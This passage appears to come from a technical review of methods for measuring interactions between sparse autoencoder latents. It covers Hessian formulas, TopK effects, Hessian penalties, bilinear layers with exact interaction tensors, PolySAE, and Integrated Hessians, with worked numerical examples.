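The formula also shows what the one-latent tests can reveal about interactions. In a diagonal entry, the product $B_{\ell j}B_{\ell j'}$ becomes the square $B_{\ell j}^2$, which is never negative. If $A_{i\ell}\,\sigma''(z_\ell)$ has the same sign for every hidden unit, the contributions to a diagonal entry can't cancel. A mixed entry then can't exceed, in magnitude, the geometric mean of the two corresponding diagonal entries, so small diagonal entries would guarantee small interactions.

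There is no such guarantee when the output weights have opposite signs. Suppose one hidden unit receives $a+b$ and another receives $a-b$, with output weights of 1 and −1, and $\sigma''$ is 0.8 for both. Each diagonal entry is $0.8 - 0.8 = 0$, while the mixed entry is $0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6$. This kind of cancellation is realistic, because the hidden units in the networks that Newgas trained to compute ANDs also had output weights of opposite sign. However, keeping a curve straight over the whole range from 0 to 5 is harder than keeping it straight at one point. The published tests are therefore some evidence against strong smooth interactions, but nobody seems to have measured how strong that evidence is.

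### Interactions that TopK hides

The Hessian formula treats the set of active latents as fixed. In a TopK SAE, a change in the input can also change which latents are active, and this alone can turn a sum into an AND.

Suppose features $a$ and $b$ are each 0 or 1, an output latent has the value $a+b$ before TopK, and a latent needs a value of at least 1.5 to be among the top 32. Either feature alone gives 1, so TopK sets the latent to zero. Both together give 2, so TopK keeps it. The mixed difference is 2, but whenever the latent is active its gradient is (1, 1) and its Hessian is zero, because the interaction comes entirely from TopK switching the latent on or off. The cutoff also depends on the other output latents, so a feature can turn this latent off just by making others stronger.

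A different problem is that the Jacobian and Hessian can miss inhibition. A latent for "red but not square" is active only when "square" is absent. If "square" always suppresses it completely, the two latents are never active together, so neither matrix ever includes an entry for the pair. The graph would show only an edge from "red".

Finding these interactions requires switching latents on and off and recomputing the output, including the TopK step. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) computes both the Jacobian and the exact changes in SAE latents across a whole transformer block. Extending the exact calculation to pairs of latents would give mixed differences.

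### Hessian penalties in image generators

*The Hessian Penalty* (Peebles et al., 2020), like Rhodes and Lee's work, tries to make each number in an image generator's code control one property, but it penalises second derivatives instead of first ones. It adds the sum of the squared off-diagonal Hessian entries to the training loss.

Computing every entry would be slow, so they estimate the sum from random directions. They choose a vector $v$ whose entries are 1 or −1 at random and compute $v^T H v$. The diagonal entries always contribute the same amount, because $v_i^2 = 1$. Any variation between random vectors must therefore come from the off-diagonal entries, and

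$$\mathrm{Var}(v^T H v) = 2\sum_{i \neq j} H_{ij}^2$$

Suppose the two entries of $v$ are independently 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the Hessian $H$ has 2 and 5 on the diagonal and 3 in both off-diagonal entries. Then $v^T H v$ is 13 if the entries of $v$ have the same sign and 1 if they differ. Its variance is 36, which is twice the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries, $2 \times (9 + 9)$.

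They compute $v^T H v$ without second derivatives by running the generator at three points:

$$v^T H v \approx \frac{G(z+\epsilon v) - 2\,G(z) + G(z - \epsilon v)}{\epsilon^2}$$

They use $\epsilon = 0.1$ and usually two random vectors, which takes five runs. Because the steps are finite, the estimate also works for piecewise linear networks, as long as a step crosses a kink.

Peebles and colleagues applied the penalty to generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce images that a second network can't tell from real ones. On computer-generated scenes with a single object, a generator with 12 code numbers used about six of them for colour, shape and position and did not use the rest. On scenes with two objects, the share of Hessians whose largest entry lay on the diagonal rose from 64% to 85%.

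That generator still used one code number for the colours of both objects, although the colours vary independently in the data. The penalty doesn't discourage this, since it applies only to interactions between different code numbers. Image quality also sometimes fell. A generator that ignores its code has a Hessian of zero, so the rest of the loss must prevent this outcome.

### What the theory guarantees

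*Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (Lachapelle, Mahajan et al., 2023) explains why such a penalty can find the right factors. It shows that the generator's Hessian is diagonal exactly when the generator is additive, meaning a sum of functions of one factor each. With two factors, if the mixed derivative is zero everywhere, $\partial f/\partial a$ depends only on $a$, and integrating it gives $f(a,b) = g(a) + h(b)$. The result also covers blocks of factors, such as the horizontal and vertical position of one object, where factors may interact within a block but not across blocks.

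The main theorem assumes that the true generator is additive. If a learned additive generator and its encoder reconstruct the data perfectly, each learned block depends on just one true block, at least locally. For the match between blocks to be the same everywhere, the possible factor values must form a connected set and each block's function must give different outputs for different inputs. The original units remain undetermined, because any reversible rescaling within a block fits equally well.

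The true generator must also be sufficiently nonlinear. A linear generator has a Hessian of zero in every basis, so a penalty on the Hessian cannot favor one set of factors over another. This suggests that penalties on the first and second derivatives could complement each other in a JSAE, since only the Jacobian penalty can help choose the features where the MLP is close to linear.

The experiments used images of two balls. In one dataset the balls moved only up and down, and the training images never showed both in the upper half. Over ten runs, the additive generator's factors scored 91.5 out of 100 for agreement with the true heights, compared with 70.6 for an unrestricted generator. The additive generator could also produce images with both balls in the upper half. But it can't represent one ball hiding another, because the hidden ball's contribution depends on where the other ball is.

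Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2024), in *Interaction Asymmetry*, allow some interactions. They assume only that parts of the same concept interact in a more complex way than parts of different concepts. They measure complexity by the order of the derivatives:

| highest order of interaction between $a$ and $b$ | condition | example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | they never affect the same output | separate pixels |
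| 1 | mixed derivative is zero | $a^2 + b^3$ |
| 2 | mixed derivative may be nonzero, but no other factor changes it, nor does $a$ or $b$ | $ab$ |

They prove that a model can separate the concepts if different concepts interact only up to one of these orders and the parts within a concept always interact at a higher order. The model must be invertible and obey the same limit on interactions between concepts, and the derivatives must satisfy further independence conditions. A model that has separated the concepts also handles new combinations of them correctly.

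The theory may connect second derivatives to binding. If the properties of one object interact more with each other than with those of other objects, the pattern of interactions could show which properties belong together. But the theorems describe how factors generate an image, not how a language model computes one feature from others.

Brady and colleagues consider penalties on high-order derivatives intractable beyond toy data. Their generator is a transformer in which each pixel attends to several slots, vectors that are each meant to represent one object. They instead penalise the products of each pixel's attention weights for different slots, which are all zero only if the pixel attends to a single slot. They combine this with a KL penalty that discourages the model from using more of the code than necessary. The table gives the average share of a pixel's derivatives that comes from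 its most influential slot. Sprites are simple shapes that rarely overlap, while the objects in CLEVR6 cast shadows and reflections on one another.

| penalties | Sprites | CLEVR6 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 57.0% | 54.8% |
| interaction only | 73.8% | 51.6% |
| KL only | 92.8% | 80.3% |
| both | 95.0% | 83.8% |

Most of the improvement comes from the KL penalty. Adding the interaction penalty gains only two to four more points, and on CLEVR6 the interaction penalty doesn't help by itself. Brady and colleagues found that the KL penalty sometimes reduces interactions indirectly, which may partly explain this.

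A higher score isn't always better, either. A decoder that processes each slot almost separately scored 95.3% on CLEVR6, but it failed to reproduce the reflections because it had removed real interactions between slots.

### A Hessian penalty for sparse autoencoders

A brief search found no SAE trained with a Hessian penalty. The method of Peebles and colleagues would be simple to adapt, since five passes through the MLP per token would give a rough estimate of the total squared interaction for each output latent. But it is the wrong objective for studying ANDs, because such penalties work best for generators whose true factors don't interact, whereas an MLP that computes "red and square" from "red" and "square" must make them interact.

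As with first derivatives, an $L_1$ penalty would do more than a sum of squares to favour a few strong interactions over many weak ones. Computing it would require the explicit formula, which is practical to evaluate with 32 active latents.

Even with an $L_1$ penalty on the mixed derivatives, training could hide an AND by changing the features. If the SAE learns the sum and difference of $a$ and $b$ instead, the mixed derivative of $ab$ disappears. With unit directions, the Hessian's diagonal entries are then 1 and −1. Penalising the whole Hessian removes this advantage, because the absolute values of its entries sum to 2 with either pair of features. TopK would also help, since representing $a$ alone would take two active latents instead of one. A combined "red square" input latent would still be an easy way to avoid the penalty, as it is with the Jacobian.

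*PolySAE* (2026) takes nearly the opposite approach by giving interactions their own weights. Its encoder is linear apart from the step that makes the latents sparse, but its decoder adds polynomial terms in which latents multiply one another. These terms share a low-dimensional projection of the latents, which keeps the number of weights manageable and lets the same patterns of interaction apply to many features. The mixed derivatives of this decoder describe how features combine within one activation vector. We would still need to differentiate the MLP to find out how it computes new features from these.

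## Bilinear layers, where the interaction tensor is exact

The Hessian of an MLP with ReLU or GELU units changes from token to token, and it can have the wrong sign for a clear AND. A bilinear MLP has neither problem, because its Hessian is the same on every input. It is a gated MLP without the nonlinear function:

$$y = P\,\big[(Wx) \odot (Vx)\big]$$

$W$ and $V$ produce the two vectors of hidden values, and $P$ maps their products back to the size of $x$. In *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, Sharkey (2023) argued that bilinear layers are much easier to analyse than ordinary MLPs. In *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024; ICLR 2025) trained language models with these layers and used the weights to calculate the interactions between SAE features.

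### Every output is a quadratic form

Hidden unit $h$ computes $(w_h \cdot x)(v_h \cdot x)$, where $w_h$ and $v_h$ are rows of $W$ and $V$. Multiplied out, this is a weighted sum of products of pairs of entries of $x$. Any output direction $u$ adds up hidden units with fixed weights, so it is also a weighted sum of such products:

$$u \cdot y = x^T Q\,x, \qquad Q = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_h (P^T u)_h \left(w_h v_h^T + v_h w_h^T\right)$$

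$Q$ is the interaction matrix for $u$. It is symmetric because $x_j x_k$ and $x_k x_j$ are the same product, so only the sum of their two weights matters. Stacking the matrices for all outputs gives the interaction tensor.

The Hessian of $x^T Q x$ is $2Q$ for every $x$. For two features that switch between 0 and 1, the mixed derivative therefore equals the mixed difference exactly, since there are no kinks between the two values. Because the Hessian is constant, a third feature can't change how the first two interact, so one bilinear layer can't compute a three-way AND. A threshold applied to the layer's output can. For example, $ab + bc + ca$ is 3 when all three features are on and at most 1 otherwise, so subtracting 1 and applying a ReLU gives a positive output only when all three are on.

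Without biases, the layer has no linear terms, but a feature can still act alone through its self-interaction $a^2$, which equals $a$ when $a$ is 0 or 1. It can also interact with a latent that is active on nearly every token. A large mixed derivative then describes the effect of one feature, not an AND of two informative ones. Adding biases to $Wx$ and $Vx$ gives the layer linear and constant terms. Pearce and colleagues say the layer can then approximate every two-input logic gate, but that training often fails to use the extra terms. They left biases out of their language models because this didn't hurt performance.

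### From weights to pairs of latents

To describe the layer in terms of features, Pearce and colleagues put one SAE before it and another after it, as in a JSAE but without a penalty on the derivatives. Let $d_j$ be the decoder direction of input latent $j$, and let $Q_i$ be the interaction matrix for the encoder direction of output latent $i$. Then

$$T_{ijk} = d_j^T Q_i\, d_k, \qquad z_i^{\text{out}} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{j,k} T_{ijk}\, z_j z_k\Big)$$

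$T_{ijk}$ is the weight on the product of input latents $j$ and $k$ in output latent $i$ before the ReLU. Each pair of different input latents occurs twice in the sum, so the mixed derivative of output latent $i$ before the ReLU is $2T_{ijk}$.

Their smallest language model has 512-dimensional activations and dictionaries of 2,048 latents, which gives each output latent about 2.1 million possible pairs of inputs. With 30 latents active on a token, 435 pairs and 30 self-interactions contribute. The 2.1 million weights all come from one symmetric 512-by-512 matrix with 131,328 distinct entries, so they are far from independent. Two input latents with similar directions must have similar interactions, whether or not the model treats them as related.

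The tensor describes the layer exactly, but the SAEs still introduce errors. If $x = \hat{x} + \epsilon$, where $\hat{x}$ is the input SAE's reconstruction, the output along $u$ is

$$\hat{x}^T Q\hat{x} + 2\,\hat{x}^T Q\,\epsilon + \epsilon^T Q\,\epsilon$$

The tensor gives only the first term. The second is an interaction between the reconstruction error and the active latents, and no entry of the tensor records it. (This follows from expanding the quadratic form.)

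### The eigenvectors of an AND

The input features needn't come from an SAE. Any symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors $v_i$ of length 1 with real eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, and in terms of these

$$x^T Q\,x = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(v_i \cdot x)^2$$

Each eigenvector contributes separately, with no cross terms. Keeping the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues gives the best approximation to $Q$ for a given number of terms.

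For the product of two features, the matrix is

$$ab = \begin{pmatrix} a & b \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1/2 \\ 1/2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} a \\ b \end{pmatrix}$$

Its eigenvalues are $+1/2$, with eigenvector $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, and $-1/2$, with eigenvector $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$. The two terms are $(a+b)^2/4$ and $-(a-b)^2/4$.

| inputs $(a, b)$ | positive term | negative term | total |
|---|---|---|---|
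| (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1,0) | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| (0,1) | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| (1,1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

One feature alone activates both eigenvectors equally, so their contributions cancel, but when both features are on, only the positive term remains. A single eigenvector can't do this, because $\lambda(v_1 a + v_2 b)^2$ is zero for each feature alone only if $v_1$ and $v_2$ are both zero. An AND of two perpendicular features therefore appears as a pair of eigenvalues of opposite sign.

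The eigenvectors don't always reveal which features go together. The matrix for $ab + cd$ has the eigenvalue $+1/2$ twice, so rotating the two eigenvectors within their plane gives an equally valid pair. An algorithm could return $(a+b+c+d)/2$ as a single direction, which doesn't show that $a$ pairs with $b$ rather than $c$. Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that an eigenvector may mix several concepts, and they expect the requirement that eigenvectors be perpendicular to cause problems when many eigenvectors matter. The tensor between SAE latents would show the two pairs directly if the dictionary had a latent for each feature.

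The decomposition recovered a known answer in an image task. Pearce and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise images similar to either a target image or its negative. They found one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector computed similarity to the target. Squaring that similarity makes the response positive for both the target and its negative.

### The sentiment-negation circuit

The main language example comes from a six-layer model with about 33 million parameters, trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this example, so it shows that such circuits exist but not how common they are.

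In layer 4, Pearce and colleagues found two output latents with nearly opposite directions (cosine similarity −0.975). Both activate on words such as "not", "never" and "wasn't". One raises the probability of positive words such as "good" and "safe", and the other of negative words such as "bad" and "hurt". They call these latents "not-good" and "not-bad", after the phrases they help to produce.

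For the "not-good" latent, the strongest interactions are between input latents for negation and input latents that promote negative words. If the context has made "bad" likely and the current word is "not", the layer promotes "good" instead. Both kinds of input latent have negligible self-interactions, so neither has much effect without the other. The interaction between negation and an input latent that promotes positive words has the opposite sign.

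This is the pattern of weights for a product, and the eigenvalues are consistent with it. One is 0.62, another is −0.66, and the rest are much smaller. A sentiment latent alone activates both of their eigenvectors about equally, so their contributions cancel. Adding a negation latent strongly activates the eigenvector with the positive eigenvalue.

Testing one latent at a time or computing a single Jacobian would not have revealed this interaction. It can't be a side effect of TopK, because the multiplication occurs before the output SAE applies its threshold.

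The two eigenvectors capture only part of the computation. Their combined contribution has a correlation of 0.66 with the latent's activation, rising to 0.76 at large activations. Squaring these correlations gives 0.44 and 0.58, so a linear fit to the two-eigenvector approximation leaves roughly half of the variance unexplained. The rest must come from smaller interactions and any effect of the output SAE's threshold.

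### How many eigenvectors a latent needs

For a broader test, Pearce and colleagues approximated many output latents with their top eigenvectors in the TinyStories model and two larger models trained on web text, with 162 and 335 million parameters. They measured the correlation between the approximation and the latent's real activation, only on tokens where the latent was active. The correlation averaged about 0.65 with a single eigenvector, and with two it exceeded 0.75 for most latents.

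These results suggest that simple quadratic functions explain much of how strongly a latent activates. They say less about ANDs, because the measurement leaves out every token on which only one of two required features is present. Suppose $a$ and $b$ vary independently and uniformly between 0.5 and 1.5 whenever both are on. The positive term $(a+b)^2/4$ then has a correlation of 0.99 with $ab$, even though it wrongly responds to each feature alone. A high score for one eigenvector is therefore compatible with both an AND and the square of a sum. (The correlation is calculated from the two formulas.)

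A matrix with few nonzero eigenvalues can also contain many interactions between latents. If all 30 active latents overlap with a single eigenvector, squaring their weighted sum produces 435 nonzero mixed terms. Conversely, ten ANDs of separate pairs need only ten mixed terms but have 20 nonzero eigenvalues. Low rank therefore gives a short description in terms of directions, but a short description in terms of latents requires sparsity.

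The output dictionary makes a large difference. Pearce and colleagues trained five SAEs on the same layer of the 335-million-parameter model, each for twice as long as the last, and approximated their latents with two eigenvectors:

| relative training time | reconstruction error | share of model performance recovered | average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.61 | 0.28 |
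| 4 | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| 16 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.59 |

The first and last dictionaries would look similar on the usual quality measures, but their latents depend on the layer's inputs in very different ways. The correlation was still rising when training stopped. An interaction that looks complicated may therefore come from an undertrained dictionary rather than the model, even when the layer's own tensor is exact.

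### The cost in performance, and what happens with depth

This analysis applies only to models trained with bilinear layers or converted to them. Pearce and colleagues compared the final loss of six-layer TinyStories models that differed only in their MLPs. SwiGLU is the gated MLP in many current language models, and ReGLU uses a ReLU in the gate.

| | bilinear | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
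| same number of passes through the data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| same training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

SwiGLU reached the bilinear model's loss with 6% fewer passes, but each pass took longer. In an informal experiment at 500 million parameters, *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* replaced the attention as well as the MLPs and needed about 4% more data to match the standard model's loss. Allowing for various caveats, its author estimates that performance overall is somewhere between 15% worse and 10% better.

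Pearce and colleagues also converted TinyLlama, an existing model with 1.1 billion parameters. They gradually removed the nonlinearity from its gates over 120 million tokens of fine-tuning, then trained it for another 280 million. Its final loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a model fine-tuned without the change, and the gap was still shrinking. Conversion therefore looks practical, but the interactions would describe the converted model, which may have learned to compute some things differently from the original.

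The Hessian is constant only for one layer at a time. A second bilinear layer multiplies quadratic functions together, giving a polynomial of degree 4, and six layers give degree 64 even without attention. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) decomposed a two-layer image classifier by treating each eigenvector of the second layer as an output direction of the first. The number of eigenvectors grows exponentially with depth, so they didn't expect the method to be useful for realistic language models.

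Some questions about deep models don't require writing out the polynomial. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) calculates how similar two whole networks are as functions by processing one layer's tensor at a time. Its measure detected an image classifier's hidden response to a small black diamond, a backdoor that comparisons on clean images missed. The measure can determine whether two networks compute the same thing, but it doesn't identify which features interact. The wider literature is still small. *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, an August 2026 survey, discusses three substantive works on interpretability.

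### Products in the decoder

*PolySAE*, which appeared in February 2026 and was presented at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning, works with ordinary language models, because its products of latents are in the SAE's decoder and not in the model:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i z_i\,a_i + \lambda_2 \sum_{i,j} z_i z_j\,b_{ij} + \lambda_3 \sum_{i,j,k} z_i z_j z_k\,c_{ijk}$$

The first sum is an ordinary decoder. The others add a direction for every pair and every triple of active latents, with learned overall weights $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$.

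With 16,384 latents, there are about 134 million pairs, so the decoder gives each latent a short list of numbers $U_{ir}$ and builds every pair's direction from shared vectors $g_r$:

$$b_{ij} = \sum_{r=1}^{R} U_{ir}\,U_{jr}\,g_r$$

For GPT-2 small, $R$ is 64, and the extra terms add about 3% to the number of parameters. This saving restricts all 134 million directions to the same 64-dimensional space.

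The researchers trained PolySAEs on four language models with up to 2 billion parameters, using three sparsity rules for each. Setting $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ to zero makes a PolySAE an ordinary SAE, so the best possible PolySAE can't reconstruct worse than the best ordinary one. But the reported reconstruction error was higher for the PolySAE in seven of the twelve comparisons, lower in three and equal in two. The differences were small and had almost no effect on the model's predictions. Still, if products of latents made up an important part of the activations, adding them should have reduced the error noticeably.

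The latents themselves did become more useful for classification. The researchers picked the latent that best separated two classes of text, such as positive and negative reviews, and scored a classifier based on it alone. The table averages this F1 score, which combines precision and recall, over six datasets and the three sparsity rules. (The averages, and the gains with five latents, are calculated from the published scores.)

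| model | ordinary SAE | PolySAE | gain with one latent | gain with five latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 66.2 | 77.9 | 11.7 | 4.1 |
| Pythia, 410 million | 66.8 | 76.3 | 9.5 | 9.0 |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 68.3 | 76.8 | 8.5 | 8.7 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 64.5 | 67.8 | 3.3 | 0.3 |

The classifier uses only the latents, not the products, so the improvement is indirect. The researchers suggest that the products absorb variation due to context, leaving each latent with a more focused meaning. This is possible, but a PolySAE also forces the columns of $U$ to be perpendicular, and that constraint alone raised the score on GPT-2 small by 2.9 points. The published ablations all keep the products, so they can't isolate the products' contribution.

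### Coffee, star and Starbucks

A decoder with pair terms could just learn which latents often occur together. To test this, the researchers compared the size of each pair's direction with how often both latents were active in a million web documents. The correlation was 0.06. In an ordinary SAE, the covariance of two latents' activations had a correlation of 0.82 with how often both were active.

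The low correlation is good evidence that PolySAE doesn't just store co-occurrence frequencies. The comparison with 0.82 adds little, because covariance measures joint activity and almost has to rise with co-occurrence. Random decoder weights would also have a correlation near zero, so the test doesn't show that the learned pairs are meaningful.

Some of these interactions look meaningful. A latent for "star" interacts strongly with one for "coffee", and both are active on "Starbucks" in a passage about espresso. An ordinary SAE's latent for "Starbucks" responds to company names such as Apple and Google. Other pairs combine "genetic" with "mod" in "genetically-modified", and "surgery" with a latent for transgender topics in "gender reassignment surgery".

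The researchers also asked a language model to rate how well 70,000 of the roughly 292,000 pairs with non-negligible interactions matched the combined concept, and 12% scored above 0.9. The model rated passages where both latents were active, and many such passages would match the combined concept regardless of what the decoder had learned. A comparison with weakly interacting pairs would show how much of the 12% is due to the interactions, but the researchers don't report one.

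A steering experiment has a similar gap, because it added only the two single-latent directions, $a_i + a_j$, and left out the interaction term $b_{ij}$. Adding the directions for "Canada" and "oil" to GPT-2's activations made it complete a sentence about a pipeline with "Keystone XL". For 21 of 27 such concepts, PolySAE directions raised the target word's rank more than ordinary SAE directions did. This supports PolySAE's individual latents but doesn't test the interactions.

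### The dictionary's interactions and the model's

A product in PolySAE's decoder needn't reflect a computation in the model, which might have looked up "Starbucks" in an early layer and written a separate direction for it. If $f$ is one output of an MLP and a PolySAE supplies its input $\hat{x}(z)$, then

$$\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial z_i\,\partial z_j} = \left(\frac{\partial \hat{x}}{\partial z_i}\right)^{\!T}\! H_f\, \frac{\partial \hat{x}}{\partial z_j} \;+\; \nabla f \cdot \frac{\partial^2 \hat{x}}{\partial z_i\,\partial z_j}$$

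The first term contains $H_f$, the MLP's own Hessian. The second comes from the decoder and can be large even if the MLP is completely linear. It is zero for an ordinary SAE, whose decoder is linear, so mixed derivatives between ordinary latents are easier to interpret as computation. (The formula is the chain rule applied twice.)

Bilinear autoencoders put the products in the encoder instead. In *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025), each latent is a product of two weighted sums of the activations, so it can detect a curved or multidimensional pattern that a single direction would miss. A later version, *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026), found that such patterns are common in language models. Different training runs produced the same subspace for a pattern but different individual latents within it. The eigenvectors of $ab + cd$ are ambiguous in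 the same way. Like PolySAE, these autoencoders describe what information is stored, not how the model computed it.

### Gated and ordinary MLPs

SwiGLU differs from a bilinear layer only in applying a nonlinear function $\sigma$ to one of the two factors. For a hidden unit $p\,\sigma(q)$ with $p = w \cdot x$ and $q = v \cdot x$, the mixed derivative is

$$\sigma'(q)\,(w_a v_b + w_b v_a) \;+\; p\,\sigma''(q)\,v_a v_b$$

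where $w_a$ and $v_a$ are the effects of feature $a$ on $p$ and $q$. In a bilinear unit, $\sigma'$ is 1 and $\sigma''$ is 0, which leaves the constant $w_a v_b + w_b v_a$. The usual SwiGLU function, $q$ times the sigmoid of $q$, gives these values:

| gate input $q$ | −5 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\sigma'(q)$ | −0.03 | −0.09 | 0.50 | 1.09 | 1.03 |
| $\sigma''(q)$ | −0.02 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 | −0.02 |

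A unit whose gate is well above zero behaves almost like a bilinear one, and a unit whose gate is well below zero contributes almost no interaction, unless $p$ is very large. Summing the bilinear formula over only the units with open gates could therefore give a rough interaction matrix for a single token. Summing over all the hidden units, as one can for a bilinear layer, would treat every gate as open at once.

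An alternative is to fit a quadratic to an existing MLP. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (Belrose and Rigg, 2025) derives the best-fitting polynomial for ordinary and gated MLPs, assuming the inputs follow a normal distribution or a mixture of normal distributions. On a small handwritten-digit classifier, quadratics explained over 95% of the variance in the network's outputs. The paper leaves transformers to future work.

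How well a quadratic fits a ReLU unit depends on the assumed distribution of the unit's input. If the input has a standard normal distribution, the best quadratic explains 97% of the variance in the output. If the mean is −2 instead of 0, the unit is active on only 2.3% of inputs and the best quadratic explains 35%. Both percentages of variance follow from the formula for the best fit. An AND of two uncommon features is usually off, so a quadratic could fit a layer well overall and still misrepresent its ANDs.

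For ordinary MLPs, researchers still rely on rough estimates of interaction. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits a model's weight matrices into components and scores each pair by how strongly both feed the same MLP neurons and how often both matter on the same token. The paper describes this measure as crude. It identifies components that could interact, but two components can share a neuron without interacting if the neuron just adds their inputs.

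## Integrated Hessians and other attributions to pairs

Attribution methods compare the input with a baseline, usually one where the features are absent, and divide the change in output among the features. This avoids relying on the mixed derivative at a single input, which can miss an AND or give it the wrong sign. Integrated gradients gives each feature one share. In 2020 Janizek and colleagues extended the method to pairs of features with Integrated Hessians.

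### Shares for single features

Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, follow the straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$ and average the derivative along it:

$$\phi_i(x) = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

The shares add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. It holds because the output's rate of change along the line is the sum of the derivatives, each multiplied by its feature's change from $x'$ to $x$.

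On the straight line from a baseline of (0,0) to (1,1), both features equal $\alpha$, which goes from 0 to 1. The derivative of $ab$ with respect to $a$ is $b$, which averages 1/2 along this line, so each feature gets an attribution of 1/2. The features would get the same attributions for the sum $(a+b)/2$.

### Applying the method to itself

Janizek and colleagues observed that the share $\phi_i$ is itself a function of the input, so integrated gradients can divide it among the features in turn. The result, $\Gamma_{ij}$, measures how much feature $j$ contributes to feature $i$'s share.

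The derivation takes two steps. Raising $x_j$ by a small amount moves the point at fraction $\alpha$ of the line by only $\alpha$ times that amount, so the derivative of $\phi_i$ with respect to $x_j$ is

$$\frac{\partial \phi_i}{\partial x_j} = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \alpha\,\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

The second step averages this derivative along the same line. At fraction $\beta$ of the way, the factor $x_i - x_i'$ has shrunk to $\beta$ times its full size, which gives

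$$\Gamma_{ij}(x) = (x_i - x_i')(x_j - x_j')\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\,\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\big(x' + \alpha\beta(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha\,d\beta$$

When $i = j$, the product rule adds a term with the first derivative:

$$\Gamma_{ii}(x) = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha\,d\beta \;+\; (x_i - x_i')^2\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\,\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i^2}\,d\alpha\,d\beta$$

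The table of $\Gamma$ values is symmetric for smooth functions. Each row sums to the corresponding feature's integrated gradient, and the whole table sums to $f(x) - f(x')$. If a feature interacts with no other, its self-term equals its integrated gradient.

For $ab$ at (1,1), the mixed derivative is 1 everywhere and $\alpha\beta$ averages 1/4 over the square, so both pair terms are 1/4. Each row must add up to 1/2, so both self-terms are also 1/4. Half of the total attribution therefore goes to the two features individually, even though $ab$ is a pure conjunction.

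The next table applies the method to the four small functions used earlier, at (1,1) with a baseline of zero. Both features get the same values because each function is symmetric. (The entries follow from the formulas. For the two functions with kinks, they are the limits as the kinks become sharp.)

| $f(a,b)$ | integrated gradient of $a$ | self-term of $a$ | each pair term | mixed difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
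| $a+b$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $ab$ | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1.2)$ | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.8 |
| $\min(1,\ a+b)$ | 0.5 | 0.67 | −0.17 | −1 |

The pair terms have the right signs and distinguish the two ANDs from the sum. But they are smaller than the mixed differences by a factor of 4 for the product, 5.2 for the ReLU gate and 5.8 for the OR-like function, so no single correction factor would convert one measure into the other.

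The mixed difference averages the mixed derivative over the whole square between the four corners, while $\Gamma_{ij}$ uses only the diagonal. The double integral in $\Gamma_{ij}$ reduces to a single integral along this diagonal, where the point a fraction $t$ of the way from the baseline has weight $-t\ln t$. This weight is zero at both ends and largest at $t \approx 0.37$.

Integrated Hessians can therefore miss an interaction off the diagonal. The latent $\mathrm{ReLU}(a - 1.5b)$ computes "red but not square". It is 1 when only red is on and 0 at the other three corners, so its mixed difference is −1. When both features are on, the latent is off along the whole line from zero, so all four terms are zero, as they would be if neither feature had any effect.

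### Who should get the credit for a conjunction

A self-term of 1/4 for $a$ is awkward, because $a$ does nothing without $b$. In *Distributing Synergy Functions*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) start by asking what a pure interaction is. They argue that if a function contains only an interaction between $a$ and $b$, a method should assign nothing to $a$ alone, $b$ alone or any other group.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that, under modest assumptions, there is only one way to split a function of continuous inputs into pure effects of this kind. For two features, the pair's part is the mixed difference, with the baseline values as "off" and the input values as "on". They call these parts synergies and classify attribution methods by how each one distributes them. If a gradient-based method meets natural continuity conditions, its attributions for products of powers, such as $ab$ or $ab^2$,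 fully determine its attributions for any function that equals its power series.

The rule for Integrated Hessians is simple. A product of $n$ different features, all at 1, puts $1/n^2$ in every cell of the $n$-by-$n$ table. The self-terms then hold $1/n$ of the total, which is half for a pair and a third for three features. For $abc$, the other two thirds go to the three pairs, although no pair has any effect without the third feature. (This follows from applying the formula to the product.)

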